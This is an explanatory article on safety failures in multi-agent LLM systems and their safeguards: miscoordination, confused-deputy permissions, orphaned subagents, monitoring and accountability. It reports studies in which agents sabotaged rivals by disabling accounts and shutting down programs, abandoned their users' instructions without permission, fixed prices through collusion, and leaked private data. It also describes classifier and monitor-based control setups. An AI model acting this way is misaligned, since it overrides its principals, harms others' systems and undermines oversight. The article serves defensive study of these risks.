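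The layer worked less well with LangGraph, where even Strict let the false claim into the final product in 23.3% of runs in one setting. It also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a team that researches recent events may have nothing comparable. The layer could also block true news. If the record already contains the confirmed claim that company 7 owns its factories, the layer would send back the report of the sale because it contradicts that claim.

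### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarises, distinguishes three main kinds of multi-agent failure. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, *conflict* is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, and *collusion* is undesirable cooperation, for example between competitors in a market.

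Reid and colleagues give an invented example of miscoordination. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference. The chatbot forwards an accurate request to a booking agent but doesn't mention where the contractor lives. The booking agent treats every traveler as an executive at head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Both agents had the goal of booking the right trip. If the chatbot had been required to use a form with fields for departure airport and cabin class, the empty fields would have prompted a question.

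Anthropic produced conflict by giving three agents incompatible instructions. All three ran the same model and had to rewrite the same program, but each had to use a different programming language and didn't know about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, in some cases by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down a rival's programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

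A truce between agents doesn't always serve their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest over which language made the program fastest, and the losers then abandoned their own users' instructions without anyone's permission. In many other runs, agents asked a person to settle the conflict, which was better because only people could reconcile the instructions.

Anthropic also observed collusion when three to eight agents sold the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched one another's prices to the penny even without any direct channel, by reading a public list. The pricing algorithms of Calvano and colleagues reached a similar result, but far more slowly.

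All three failures can therefore also occur in classical MARL, but a MARL designer can check the reward functions for conflicting goals before training starts. In an LLM team, a conflict can arise during a run because two people, or two orchestrators, write incompatible briefs. A false statement that spreads through a team does not fit neatly into any of the three categories, since the agents may be cooperating exactly as intended.

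### Permissions that pass from agent to agent

A warehouse robot has the same set of actions throughout its task, but an orchestrator in an LLM team can create agents and grant them tools, so permissions within the team can change from minute to minute.

One danger is an old security problem called the *confused deputy*, in which an agent without permission for an action gets another agent to carry it out. Suppose subagent 3 can read websites but can't send email. A website offers detailed figures to anyone who sends in their own research, so subagent 3 asks the team's email agent to send the draft comparison. The email agent is allowed to send messages and assumes the orchestrator has approved this one. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. The OpenAI agent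 made a similar mistake when it accepted a peer's "GO" as authorisation.

Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at each delegation, so that a subagent has only the permissions of its creator that its task requires. They also recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, because the situation may have changed since the task began. In the example, the harness would check whether the orchestrator had approved this particular email, not just whether the email agent may send email.

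A team can have broad permissions even when each agent's permissions are narrow. If one agent can read confidential files and another can post online, the two can publish the files by passing a message. The team's permissions therefore depend on which agents can message each other, so a harness may need to restrict messages as well as tools. Telling agents to keep secrets is a weak substitute for these restrictions. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries despite explicit privacy instructions.

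Subagents can also outlive the agent that created them. If an operator stops an orchestrator but its subagents keep running, there may be nobody supervising them or even aware that they are active. A harness can pass the shutdown signal to every subagent, give each one a time limit, and cap how many run at once. It also has to signal when permissions are withdrawn, because an agent that checked its permissions only at the start of a long task will keep acting on the old ones.

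### Testing a team that doesn't exist yet

The warehouse designer can test the same three robots that will later do the work, but an LLM team may not exist until a user makes a request. If an orchestrator can create up to five subagents and give each any combination of three tools, there are 8 combinations of tools and 1,287 possible teams, including the one with no subagents, before counting different briefs or rules about which agents can exchange messages.

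Testing each agent alone doesn't solve the problem. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that conformity and behaviour resembling collusion arose fairly often without any instruction, and that safeguards on individual agents couldn't prevent them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set out to test agents working alone, but some of them formed a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that current evaluations don't measure what agents can do, or tend to do, together.

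Reid and colleagues suggest assembling the whole system in a controlled environment, starting with a few agents and limited actions, then making it larger and more realistic. Testers can also introduce faults, such as a missing subagent, a late reply or a corrupted report, to see whether the team stops them from spreading. For the battery team, a tester could alter one company's capacity figure and check whether the error reaches the final comparison. Such tests are expensive because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so each test must be repeated many times.

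A developer can make testing easier by limiting which subagents the orchestrator may create. An orchestrator that has to choose among four kinds of subagent with fixed tools gives the developer fewer teams to test, but it may have no suitable subagent for an unexpected task.

### Where a person can step in

A person who wants to change a robot team's behaviour can stop the robots and retrain them, or change the reward. An LLM team has many more places to intervene while it runs, including the orchestrator, a single subagent, a shared file or a permission, but it can be hard to tell which intervention will work. For example, a new instruction to the orchestrator won't reach subagents that read their briefs only at the start, and a correction to one subagent may not reach others that made the same mistake.

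The Fermat experiments show two ways of directing a large team with little human intervention. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents during the first proof, from September 2026, but wrote no mathematics and no code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. No researcher steered the later run with 1,000 agents. Martin says the other agents had instructions to ask the lead when a task was unclear, and the automatic reminders encouraged the lead to keep going without telling it what to do.

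In this arrangement, people control the agents mostly through rules set beforehand. The agents' sandboxes had no internet access and connected to the outside only through a gateway. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran and could stop it. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards.

People could not have done the classifier's job. If each of 1,000 agents takes one action per minute and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to assess each action, the team needs 500 reviewers working without a break. Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers start to approve actions by reflex, often long before anything visibly goes wrong. They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the workload exceeds it. Software can review minor, reversible actions, which leaves people more time for the few that matter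 most.

An organisation can also test its reviewers by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. Reviewers need the power to pause the team or undo its work, because otherwise they can only record the problems they find.

### Who is responsible

Suppose the battery comparison counts a shared factory twice, and the user invests based on the inflated total. None of the steps that led to the error was clearly unreasonable. The user didn't say how to treat shared factories, the orchestrator asked each subagent for "the company's capacity", and two subagents followed their briefs by each including the factory's full capacity.

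Reid and colleagues give three reasons why a failure can be hard to trace to its cause: the record may be incomplete, the record may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step. Better logs solve the first problem and help with the second. In the third case, which includes the shared factory, the participating agents caused the outcome only as a group.

The problem resembles credit assignment, but errors can't average out over many runs, because an investigator usually has only one.

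Identifying the agent at fault doesn't determine who should be held accountable for the error. If several agents use the same account, the logs may not show which of them acted or for whom. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving every running agent a separate identity, linked to a named person who oversees it. They also advise organisations to assign accountability before anything goes wrong, for instance to the system's owner or whoever approves certain actions. Assigning it in advance works even when no single step caused the harm, and it avoids blaming an agent that no one can meaningfully punish.

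### Safeguards that teams make easier

Dividing work among agents can also make a system safer. A checker that starts with its own context doesn't carry over the reasoning that produced the answer, so it may be less biased toward that answer. It will be more useful if it also runs a different model or relies on something other than a language model.

The agents wrote the Fermat proofs in Lean, a language whose software verifies every step, so a false lemma could not enter a finished proof just because many agents accepted it. However, Lean does not check whether the theorem proved is the one people wanted. For the September proof, Anthropic used a second program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, a standard library of formal mathematics. Most tasks have no equivalent of either check, so the Fermat team's success is weak evidence that a similar team could do reliable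 market research.

Separate agents can also have separate permissions. A subagent that reads unknown websites doesn't need permission to send email or edit files, and without it, a misleading page can at worst make the subagent write a bad report. A single agent with every tool could act on the page directly. The benefit is lost if another agent follows the bad report without checking it, so narrow permissions work best alongside checks on requests.

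Finally, LLM agents usually exchange messages that people can read. An engineer can read a brief directly and often see that it omits something important, whereas if two trained robots signal with red and blue flashes, the engineer has to work out the code from their behaviour. Readable messages help only if someone reads them in time. Reid and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning may not match what the model does, and that training for better performance could make agents' messages harder for people to understand.
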